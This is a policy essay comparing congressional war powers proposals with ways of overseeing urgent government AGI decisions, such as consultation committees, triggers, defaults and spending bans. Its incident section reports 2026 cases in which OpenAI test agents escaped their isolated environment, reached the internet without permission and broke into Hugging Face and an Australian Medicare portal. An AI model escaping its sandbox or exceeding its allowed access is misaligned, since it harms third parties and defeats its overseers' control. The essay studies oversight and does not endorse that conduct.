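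Their main change would shorten the 20-day period for defensive action to less than a week. They cited nearly 40 reports, filed by presidents under the 1973 law, that described actual or imminent hostilities in response to a threat or to protect or rescue Americans. Thirty of those operations ended within two days. Congress had also acted quickly after large attacks, declaring war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and authorizing force three days after 11 September 2001.

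The figures show that a one-week limit would rarely interfere with a rescue. They give less assurance that Congress would authorize force in time after a serious attack on a divided country. Congress was nearly unanimous in both cited cases, and under the Senate bill 41 senators could block an authorization. A one-week limit would be safer with the House version's ban on filibusters and a timetable short enough to produce a vote before funding ended.

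The Brookings speakers doubted that Congress would soon replace the 1973 law. Bridgeman suggested using the annual defense authorization act to make smaller changes, including a shorter clock, a definition of hostilities, a stronger funding cutoff and a right to sue. She thought delayed effective dates might attract members of both parties. That seems sensible, because Republicans could vote for limits that wouldn't apply to Trump, and neither party would know which president the limits would restrain.

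Executive Functions' *A Different Way for Congress to Confront the President on War Powers* recommended that Congress formally state its constitutional position, as an option for members who would not vote to end this war. Its author expected a veto but thought even a veto would put the president's view on record. Such a statement might influence a future court, but it would add little to the June resolution's power to stop a president.

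The standing cutoff returned in 2026 in Larson's bill to add a spending ban to the 1973 law and in Bridgeman and Finucane's plan. Neither their article nor the Brookings discussion proposed a consultation committee. Kaine, who had once wanted one, was working on withdrawal votes and the Iran spending ban. Members still complained about being left out, and Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, said in November that the administration needed to "come and talk with us and consult with us". But by then opponents had won a vote in each house without stopping the war, which is probably why they were asking for control of the money.

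## The AI incidents of 2026 and who was told

A president decides when to start a war, so a law can require him to consult Congress first. Such a requirement would not have covered the best-known AI incidents of 2026. In those incidents, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human supervision, broke into other organizations' computers, and the company running the agents didn't know at the time. People did make some of the decisions, such as whether to restart a test or release a model, but they worked for a company.

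### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents being tested got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf dated the intrusion to 11–13 July, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours, according to OpenAI's findings.

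On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents take over two Hugging Face user accounts and probe the site | Nobody at OpenAI, according to the researcher who later found the activity |
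| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after heavy agent activity causes an outage | The staff handling it, who did not see its wider significance |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system hacked it | The public, but not whose agents they were |
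| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

The most important human decision came in early July, when OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its hacking tests. Within days the agents were inside Hugging Face. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents reaching the internet about six weeks earlier, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. If a congressional committee had asked those leaders in the first week of July whether anything was wrong, they could honestly have said that they had fixed a software outage.

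The federal government first heard about the hack from the victim, Hugging Face, which had already called the FBI when OpenAI contacted it on or around 20 July, according to Reuters' sources. OpenAI said the Reuters account contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing its own Safety and Security Committee but did not mention notifying any government. On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had received a briefing (CNA, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*).

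Outsiders kept finding more after OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered the 13 May probing only in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He thought catching it in May could have prevented the July attack. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity went beyond what the August report described. The company had acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public. A report to Congress in the first days would therefore have been badly incomplete, even if everyone had been candid.

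### The Medicare portal and the release of Astra

The longest delay was in telling a foreign government. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later and 15 days after OpenAI had published its technical report on Hugging Face. No war powers proposal addresses such a delay, because all of them concern what a president owes Congress. A president who followed all of them would still have had nothing to report until someone told him about the incident.

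In the third case, OpenAI made a deliberate choice. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in the company's own risk framework. It began releasing the model on 3 September. Because the warning was public, members of Congress could have read it the same day and had 27 days to ask questions, far more notice than the Gang of Eight had before the Iran war. But the decision was OpenAI's, and the company would have been free to ignore an objection from 20 congressional leaders.

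### The war powers clocks applied to AI

Four time limits from the war powers proposals can be applied to these cases. The 2008 and 2014 proposals allow three days for delayed consultation. The 2021 limits are seven days for a full report and 20 days for authorization. The 2008 draft, as Baker reads it, also allows 30 days for a vote.

The next table counts these periods from the start of each intrusion and, for Astra, from OpenAI's warning.

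| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 July | 18 June | 7 August |
| 3 days | 14 July | 21 June | 10 August |
| 7 days | 18 July | 25 June | 14 August |
| 20 days | 31 July | 8 July | 27 August |
| 30 days | 10 August | 18 July | 6 September |
| Date to compare | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | The government received word on 10 September | Release began on 3 September |

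In the Hugging Face case, the three-day and seven-day clocks would have run out before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The 20-day clock would have left 11 days for a decision, but the intrusion had ended on 13 July, so Congress could not have stopped it. In the Medicare case, even the 30-day clock would have run out 54 days before the Australian government heard anything.

The deadlines fit Astra better. A committee that had to hear from the decision-maker within three or seven days could have met well before the release, and a 20-day deadline for approval would have fallen a week before it. But a vote on day 30 would have come three days after OpenAI began releasing the model. If the clock had started with the release, as the war powers clocks start with the fighting, the vote would have been due on 3 October.

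These periods were meant for deliberate military action, so it may seem unfair to apply them to accidents. One could count from the day somebody discovered the problem, but at Hugging Face that could mean at least three different days. A 20-day clock that started on 26 May, when agents reached the internet and an internal team noticed, would have expired on 15 June, almost four weeks before the break-in. A clock that started on 5 July would have expired on 25 July, and one that started on 20 July would have expired on 9 August. A company's lawyers would prefer the last date, much as presidents have preferred readings of the 1973 law under which the clock has not yet started. Counting from discovery also gives a company some reason not to look too closely for problems.

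OpenAI acted quickly once it understood that something serious was happening. It began stopping the active test runs on 19 July, the day of the security alert. It later deactivated the unreleased model behind most of the attack, restricted researchers' access to it and delayed some of the company's largest training runs. If a government were in charge, officials would have to make urgent AGI decisions like these. The long delay came earlier, between the first warning signs in May and the alert in July. A deadline for decisions would not have shortened it, because nobody with the power to act knew there was a decision to make.

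### Decisions a government would make itself

A consultation duty on the president would apply more naturally if the government built the most capable AI systems in a state-run project, or took control of a company's models and computers in an emergency. Officials would then have to make choices that companies made in 2026, as well as some that no company could make:

- whether to start a training run, and whether to halt it after a warning sign
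- whether to resume testing after a system has escaped its limits, as OpenAI did in July
- whether to connect a system to the internet or to government networks
- whether to use it in a military or covert operation, including a cyberattack
- whether to release it to the public or share it with an ally
- whether to tell another country that the system has entered its computers
- whether to seize a private company's model or data center, and when to give it back

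The Trump administration had already made a few decisions of this kind without running a project of its own. It temporarily restricted OpenAI and Anthropic to stop foreign adversaries from misusing their technology, according to the Czech site natoaktual.cz's summary of a Washington Post report. In September the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

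Earlier, in May, Trump scrapped an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. A White House team had spent months negotiating it, but his AI adviser, David Sacks, persuaded him to drop it in a last-minute call, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. The decision surprised and displeased Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. If a president can reverse months of work without his chief of staff knowing in advance, congressional leaders probably wouldn't be told beforehand either, unless a law required it.

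The war powers proposals would cover only a small part of the list above. A decision to halt training or release a model is not combat, so it would never trigger consultation under the 2008 and 2014 proposals. The 2021 bill applies in cyberspace, but only to lethal or potentially lethal force. An AI-directed attack on a hospital's power supply might qualify, but an agent that entered a health insurance portal and hurt nobody would not, even if it belonged to the Pentagon.

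### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

As of December 2026, the federal government relied largely on voluntary cooperation from AI companies. Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, after dropping the plan for an extended review. The order came with a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models, but the administration did not publish the framework. On 9 September a group of policy advocates asked Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to these models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). This secrecy makes it harder for anyone outside the executive branch to tell whether a review took place or what it found.

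On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as effectively letting the industry police itself. The accord covers companies' internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it would risk his displeasure, which may matter a great deal to a firm that wants government contracts, but that risk is not a legal duty to report.

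Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) reprints the announcement in full. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles, and the announcement does not mention Congress.

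The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the Force's leaders had warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

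The warning addresses the right problem, given how late the news came in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases. The consequences for a company that ignored it are less clear. Participants in the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan relays. A reporting system also cannot help with events that a company has failed to notice, as was the case at OpenAI for most of May, June and July.

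The Force also has the stated task of keeping America ahead in AI, which may sometimes conflict with caution. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Officials could still order a pause after a serious warning, but they would have to weigh that against the lead they are supposed to protect, without anyone from another branch taking part.

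Two other bodies send information the same way. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November, is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it when they open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle, except in an emergency. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* adds that the department wants to strengthen routine reporting on AI's risks.

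### What Congress would hear

Some existing laws would require the executive branch to tell Congress about particular uses of AI. The War Powers Resolution would apply if a president sent troops into hostilities, whether or not he used an AI system. If an AI system attacked a foreign network from a data center in Virginia and no troops were deployed, executive lawyers would probably deny that the president had introduced forces into hostilities, much as they did over Libya and Yemen.

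The covert action law is a better fit for a secret operation. A president who wanted an AI system to secretly disrupt a foreign government's computers would need to sign and report a finding, as for any other covert action. But the procedure depends on a president deciding to act. If an agent in a state-run project entered a foreign portal on its own, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, nobody would have signed a finding. A neighboring section of the same law requires intelligence agencies to keep the two committees informed of their activities, including significant failures. That would probably cover such an accident at the National Security Agency, but it would not cover one at the Commerce Department or a private company.

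Clayton's other job, director of national intelligence, gives Congress a way to question him about the Force. He had a confirmation hearing before the Senate Intelligence Committee in July, as a photograph in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) shows, and the intelligence committees oversee the agencies he directs. They can call him to testify and ask what companies have reported to the Force. He could answer that he runs the Force for the president, not as head of the intelligence agencies, and the committees would then have to decide how hard to press him.

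The November election may make that pressure stronger. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the new Democratic majorities would investigate what AI companies had done over the previous two years. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents from the companies without waiting for the White House to pass them on. Such an investigation could establish when OpenAI's staff first understood what their agents were doing, but it would begin at least five months after the break-in.

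## Which features would work for urgent AGI decisions

Congress can investigate the incidents of 2026 after the fact. But if the federal government built AGI itself, officials would have to make some choices within hours, and an investigation months later could not change them. Several features of the war powers proposals might let Congress take part in such choices. The sponsors designed the proposals for wars, so any judgment about how these features would work for AI is an inference from their wording and the record of earlier laws.

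### Plans for a state project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to The Washington Times (2024), it also wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud computing and data center companies. Commissioners told Axios (2025) that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program both relied on contracts with industry. A modern project would probably do the same, so officials would direct systems that private companies had partly built and might still run.

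Harrigan (2026), a North Carolina congressman, proposed a more detailed plan in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which he offered to the annual defense bill. It would have the Pentagon assess the value of a centralized, highly secure AGI project of its own, including the chain of command and emergency plans. The Pentagon would also hold crisis exercises and plan how to work with AI companies in an emergency. It would report to the armed services committees within 180 days, again within another 180 days, and then every year. Congress would learn about preparations from these reports, but the amendment does not require the Pentagon to consult anyone before making a particular decision.

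*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to approve or reject key decisions, particularly about training new models and expanding a system's permissions. This would constrain a president much more than consultation would, but members of Congress would have no part in individual decisions.

### Membership by office

Choosing members by the office they hold would suit AI as well as war, but the 2008 list would need different offices. It has no seat for the Senate Commerce Committee, which received Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill to make developers submit advanced models for government testing. The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) also covers committees as varied as Judiciary, Banking, and Energy and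 Commerce.

The consultation committee would grow from 20 members to 24 if it added the chairmen and senior minority members of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. For a purely domestic decision, such as whether to resume a training run, those four could instead replace the foreign affairs leaders.

Several Democratic senators proposed a new AI committee in 2026, though for continuing oversight rather than urgent consultation. Ruben Gallego asked for one on 9 September. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, the committee should have bipartisan leadership and subpoena power, and must hold hearings in response to national security concerns. Ben Ray Luján made a similar request on 24 September, arguing that task forces and working groups could not replace a standing institution. His letter did not propose a membership, according to *Luján Calls for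 Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

The idea then became part of the contest to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. A letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) urged both candidates to consider a select committee with "power and resources". Chris Van Hollen promised a joint committee of both houses (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, also called for a joint committee, because of the danger from AI systems that carry out AI research. But Van Hollen lost to Chuck Schumer on 1 December by 38 votes to 12 (WPXI, *The Latest*). Schumer's spokeswoman had said he was working on an AI agenda with the incoming heads of the existing committees.

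Those committees may resist a rival. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who was about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics. A consultation committee of existing committee leaders avoids much of this conflict, because those leaders keep their jurisdictions and gain a seat.

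Gallego's subpoena power would still be useful. The 2008 committee depends on information from the president, but with a subpoena it could get information from a contractor that had tested the model. Enforcing a subpoena can take months, so the power would help the committee more before an urgent decision than during one.

### Staff and regular meetings

A permanent staff matters more for AI than for war. Most congressional leaders have some experience judging proposed air strikes, but few could assess a report on how a model behaved in testing. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that lobbyists can more easily manipulate inexperienced congressional staff, and suggests a technology committee with expert staff in each house. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for restoring the in-house technology advisers that Congress lost in 1995.

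IFP, a think tank, proposes giving the Commerce Department's AI testing center at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials directly. A stronger testing center would produce better evidence, but it belongs to the executive branch. If the executive branch also ran the AGI project, Congress would need its own staff to check the center's conclusions. The Kaine-McCain bill would be a poor model for this because it makes staff optional.

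Members could ask, without being engineers, who can shut the system off, what went wrong in testing, and what the country would lose by waiting a week. Staff could tell them whether the answers matched the test records. Even experts would have a limited understanding of the system, though. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, said it was getting harder to understand why the models act as they do, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

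Regular meetings before a crisis would probably be the most useful feature to keep. A government project would train and test a model over months, so a committee that met monthly could learn what the model did well, where it failed and how officials hoped to use it. Members would then already understand the model if the president wanted a decision within two days. Neither committee proposal sets a minimum frequency for meetings before a conflict begins, so a version for AI would have to set one from the start of the project.

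Congress has had occasional briefings instead. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group arranged three educational sessions for senators in the summer of 2023, ending with the first classified AI briefing for the whole Senate. In September 2026 Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on AI testing, Chinese access to advanced chips and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. A one-time briefing can explain the general danger, but it won't keep members up to date on a particular system.

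### A trigger for decisions that take an hour

The one-week trigger in the 2008 and 2014 proposals is a rough measure of a war's importance, but duration is almost useless for judging the importance of an AI decision. An official can release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in an hour. Other people can then copy them, and no government can undo the release.

Computing power is easier to measure. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover developers whose systems cross a computing threshold, as explained in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause the development of systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. A common estimate of the operations used in training is

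6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the line.

Developers can make this calculation before training begins, so the threshold would work well for a decision to start a large run. It would work badly for later decisions, such as giving a finished model control of a weapons system, which requires no more training. A fixed threshold also covers less over time, because developers learn to get the same performance with less computing.

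A trigger based on capability would follow the danger more closely. Harrigan's amendment defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyberattacks, persuasion and self-improvement. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But someone has to decide whether a model meets the definition, usually after training has finished. Executive branch lawyers could dispute the meaning of "human expert performance" as they have disputed the meaning of "hostilities" since 1973.

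Harrigan's amendment would also have the Pentagon keep internal definitions of different levels of AGI. That would be reasonable for planning, but if those definitions also decided when the Pentagon had to consult Congress, it could avoid the duty by changing them. Better measurement would reduce this problem. Harrigan co-leads the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Congressman Whitesides says would have the government track how far AI systems are improving themselves.

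*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes an expert board that would have to approve any expansion of a system's permissions. Such an expansion could be a third kind of trigger. Someone normally has to approve a model's connection to a military network, issue its credentials or let it act without a person's agreement. These acts are identifiable, happen when the decision is made and leave records that staff could inspect.

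| Trigger | When officials can apply it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| More than a week of combat | When they expect or see a long conflict | Releases, network access and short attacks |
| Computing power used in training | Before a training run | New uses of a finished model |
| Capability | After testing | Dangerous abilities that tests fail to reveal |
| Access | When someone grants a permission | Access that a model obtains by itself |

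Access is probably the best main trigger for consultation, but the law would need a short list of permissions that count. Without one, officials would have to consult the committee whenever a model received a new password. The list could include control of weapons or offensive cyber operations, power to change government networks, and permission to train or modify other models. Releasing weights should count too, because it gives outsiders access to the model.

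A president could still divide a large permission into many small ones, as presidents have divided a war into separate rounds of fighting. The law could prevent this by counting together all the permissions a model has at any one time. A computing threshold could exclude ordinary software, and a separate duty to report unauthorized access would cover cases like those of 2026, in which no official had granted access.

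### The secrecy exception

Both committee proposals allow consultation to be delayed by up to three days for secrecy. A model could take over a network and do permanent damage in that time, so the exception would defeat the purpose of consulting about AI. A delay of a few hours might be tolerable if the model's access remained easy to revoke in the meantime.

The exception would also work better if it covered particular facts instead of the entire decision. Members need to know that the president is considering giving a model control and what could go wrong, but they don't need the model's weights or the details of an undisclosed software flaw it plans to exploit. Officials could withhold those technical details indefinitely and still consult members before acting.

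### Votes, defaults and lapsing permissions

A vote after 30 days or more, as in the 2008 draft, would only record Congress's opinion of a single irreversible act, such as releasing a model. A forced vote is more useful for continuing control, because Congress can still end an arrangement it dislikes. The vote would have to produce an enforceable law, as the approval resolution in the Kaine-McCain bill would, and neither a committee nor a filibuster should be able to block it.

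If Congress does nothing, the 2008 draft lets an action continue and the 2021 bill makes it stop. Stopping has a fairly clear meaning in a war, but it could mean several things for an AI system. Developers can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy, but switching off a model defending a military network could leave the network exposed unless human operators are ready to replace it. The default for AI should therefore be the choice officials can most easily reverse. A model would stay unreleased, and people would keep approving each operation, until Congress authorized a change.

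By the same reasoning, a president should be able to halt a training run or revoke a model's access without waiting for anyone. Seizing a private laboratory, even in the name of safety, is different because it gives him control of a powerful system. Returning the laboratory to its owners after a fixed period would be the more cautious default, unless Congress authorized him to keep it or the owners could not run it safely.

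The AI bills set different defaults, though executive agencies would grant the approvals. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a company could not deploy an advanced model in interstate or foreign commerce until it met the bill's criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Sanders-Casar bill would pause development and later require federal approval to deploy. The Frontier Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would normally let a company continue, but the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its work if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

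These rules make sense when the government regulates a private company, but in a state project the same branch would build the model and approve it. Some of the rules might not apply at all. A model the Pentagon used only for military operations would probably not count as deployed in commerce, and the Frontier Act's audits depend on a company's revenue and resources. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praised the Hawley-Blumenthal bill for giving the government a way to understand what developers were building. Congress would need a similar way to understand the government's own models.

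The 2021 bill's limited authorizations would suit AI well. An authorization could specify one model, the networks it may enter and the tasks it may perform. The bill's two-year limit is too long for technology that developers replace every few months. An authorization for AI could lapse after six months, or earlier if the project substantially changed the model or gave it new permissions. Without the early lapse, a much more capable successor might operate under the authorization Congress gave for the original model.

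### What a spending ban could reach

A state project needs public money for chips, electricity and staff, so a funding ban could stop a long training run. The ban would be less effective against a finished model running in a data center the government had already paid for. The project would still need electricity and operators, but running the model for a few weeks would cost far less than building it.

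A privately funded laboratory could continue with its own money despite a spending ban. Congress could forbid agencies to sign contracts with it, which would end the government's use of its models and might reduce its revenue. That would work best against a company that depended on federal business. Multiyear contracts like those the US-China commission recommended could weaken the ban if the government had already committed the money.

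Congress could also deny a laboratory the use of federal computing centers, but to limit its use of its own chips, Congress would have to regulate private training directly. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would fine companies at least $1 million a day for violations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. At the minimum fine, a year of violations would cost $365 million, which a large AI company might treat as a business expense. The Sanders-Casar bill would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years in some cases, which would give executives and engineers a personal reason to comply, as the Antideficiency Act does for federal officials.

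A ban on access would be faster than either. The government controls its own networks, classified data and weapons, so Congress could forbid officials to connect a model to them without authorization. An administrator could revoke the model's credentials in minutes, no matter who built it. The company could still train the model or sell it elsewhere. To prevent that too, Congress would need something like the Frontier Act's power to suspend development, along with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require companies to maintain ways to shut down their advanced systems.

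Congress probably has a stronger constitutional claim to require that an officer approve each cyberattack than to limit a president's power to use force. The Constitution lets Congress make rules for the government and regulation of the armed forces, and an approval requirement would fit that description fairly well. A president could still object that the commander in chief decides how to carry out an operation, especially during an attack.

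### An order to hand over cyber operations

Suppose a president orders a state AGI project to put a new model in charge of the military's cyber operations within 48 hours. Officers have approved every operation until now, but the new model will choose targets and act by itself. It takes over on day 2. On day 4 it disables another country's military communications without injuring anyone. On day 8 it cuts the power to a naval base and a nearby hospital, and the next day the other country fires on American ships.

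The combined design in the last column uses the 2008 draft's consultation committee and three features of the 2021 bill: the authorization requirement, the 20-day emergency limit and the spending ban. It also adds a trigger based on access. In an emergency, the president may let the model defend American military networks, but an officer must still approve any attack outside them.

| Day | 2008 draft | 2021 bill | Combined design |
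|---|---|---|---|
| 0: the order | No duty to consult | Authorization needed only if hostilities are more likely than not | Classified report to the committee |
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing | Committee meets the president |
| 2: the handover | Nothing | In an emergency, written notice to Congress if the order counts as sending forces into hostilities | No handover without authorization; in an emergency, limited defensive control |
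| 4: communications attack | Probably nothing | Probably not hostilities | An officer must approve it |
| 8: power cut | Probably nothing | Hostilities begin; funding stops unless Congress has authorized them or the president can claim an emergency | An officer must approve it, and Congress must authorize it unless it answers an attack or immediate threat |
| Later | Consultation by about day 17 if fighting continues | In an emergency, authorization by day 28 or withdrawal by day 38 | Model loses emergency control on day 22 without authorization |

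Under the 2008 draft, the committee would hear about the conflict only after the decision that led to it, because the handover is not a combat operation and neither cyberattack is clearly one. Once the other country fired, repelling its attack would be exempt until the fighting had lasted more than a week. On Baker's reading, Congress would vote around day 39, or about a week later if the exemption had delayed the process. That vote would be on the war and might not decide whether the model should stay in charge.

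Another federal law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. The committees would therefore probably hear about the communications attack by day 6, but they might not learn from the notice that a model had chosen the target.

The 2021 bill does better because it covers cyberspace and potentially lethal force. If the president expected the model to make potentially lethal attacks that weren't in response to an attack or immediate threat, he would need authorization before the handover. If he didn't get it, the spending ban would apply. But he could say he expected only network defense and harmless disruption, and the bill would then have little effect until the hospital lost power.

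Its reporting rules also fit badly. The president's notice is due 48 hours after he orders forces into hostilities, but he gave his only order on day 0 and the model chose the lethal attack on day 8. His lawyers could argue that he never ordered hostilities. They might even claim that the model was not part of "United States forces", which the bill defines by the people involved. A court might well reject that argument because officers ran the system and the bill covers remote force. A new law would be safer if it treated giving a model the power to attack as an order to use force.

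The combined design applies on day 0, while the handover is still undecided. Ordinarily, officers would keep control unless Congress approved the handover. The committee could tell the president on day 1 that the tests were inadequate, and its staff could check his claims against what they had learned at earlier meetings. His officials would also know that they could not lawfully connect the model without an authorization.

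In an emergency, the model could start defending American networks on day 2. The president would send a full report and request an authorization by day 7, and both houses would vote before day 22 under a timetable that no committee or filibuster could block. If Congress refused, officers would take over again. The ten extra days that the 2021 bill allows for withdrawing troops would run to day 32, but returning control to humans in an orderly way might take much less time if the operators had kept their posts.

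Congress might reasonably choose a limit shorter than 20 days here. Bridgeman and Finucane's one-week limit for war could end money for defense during an attack. After a cutoff here, the country would lose speed, which might be a serious loss against a rival's AI, but it would still have the human-approved defense it used before the handover.

The combined design still depends on the president being honest about whether there is an emergency, because nobody can review his claim within two days. A rule that requires an officer's approval works only if the model cannot get around it, and limits on access did not stop the agents in the July break-in.

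### Delay, leaks and approval by a few

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He was objecting to hasty legislation, but the same fear applies to any duty that slows a government AI project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that officials would have to balance the need to test methods of controlling AI against "an imperative for speed". A rival's AI might also attack faster than officers could approve a response.

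Consultation would add about a day in the worked example, and the project would have spent months preparing for that day. Getting authorization could take much longer. Congress could reduce the delay by authorizing a few defensive uses in advance, for named networks and a fixed period. A model could then respond to an attack within seconds, under limits that members had debated months earlier. The law would still need an emergency exception for threats that nobody had foreseen.

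Delay would remain a drawback if Congress refused to authorize a capability that a rival already had. Whether the delay made the country less safe would depend on how reliable the capability was. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that some people in the industry, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned the United States against such a race.

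A committee of 24 members and a staff would be more likely to leak than the Gang of Eight. Foreign spies would pay far more for a leading model's weights than for the date of a raid, but the committee would never need to hold the weights. Staff could read test results in a secure room at the project. An enemy might attack before a handover if it learned the date, which is a good reason to limit the number of staff who know it. But a president who did not trust the members would probably tell them as little as he could.

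Secrecy also harms the public. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who both work on AI policy, criticized Schumer's nine closed "AI Insight Forums" in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). Technology executives met senators there without the public or press, and the Senate never released a full record. The article blames the closed sessions in part for Congress's failure to pass AI bills, which is hard to establish because the bills faced other obstacles too. But the same executives could have an even larger advantage in a consultation committee if its members heard mainly from the project's own contractors.

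A few leaders should not be able to approve a handover on behalf of Congress, and under *Chadha* a law probably could not give them that power. In the combined design, the committee can only advise, and authorization must come from a law. The president could still cite a meeting with the committee as evidence of support, as Bush's advisers did with the surveillance program.

The law could require the consultation committee to record any member's objection and show it to every member of Congress before the vote. It could also require a short public notice that the government had given a model a new kind of authority, without naming the networks or targets. The notice might have to wait until the immediate danger had passed, but members would still vote knowing that the public would eventually learn what they had authorized.
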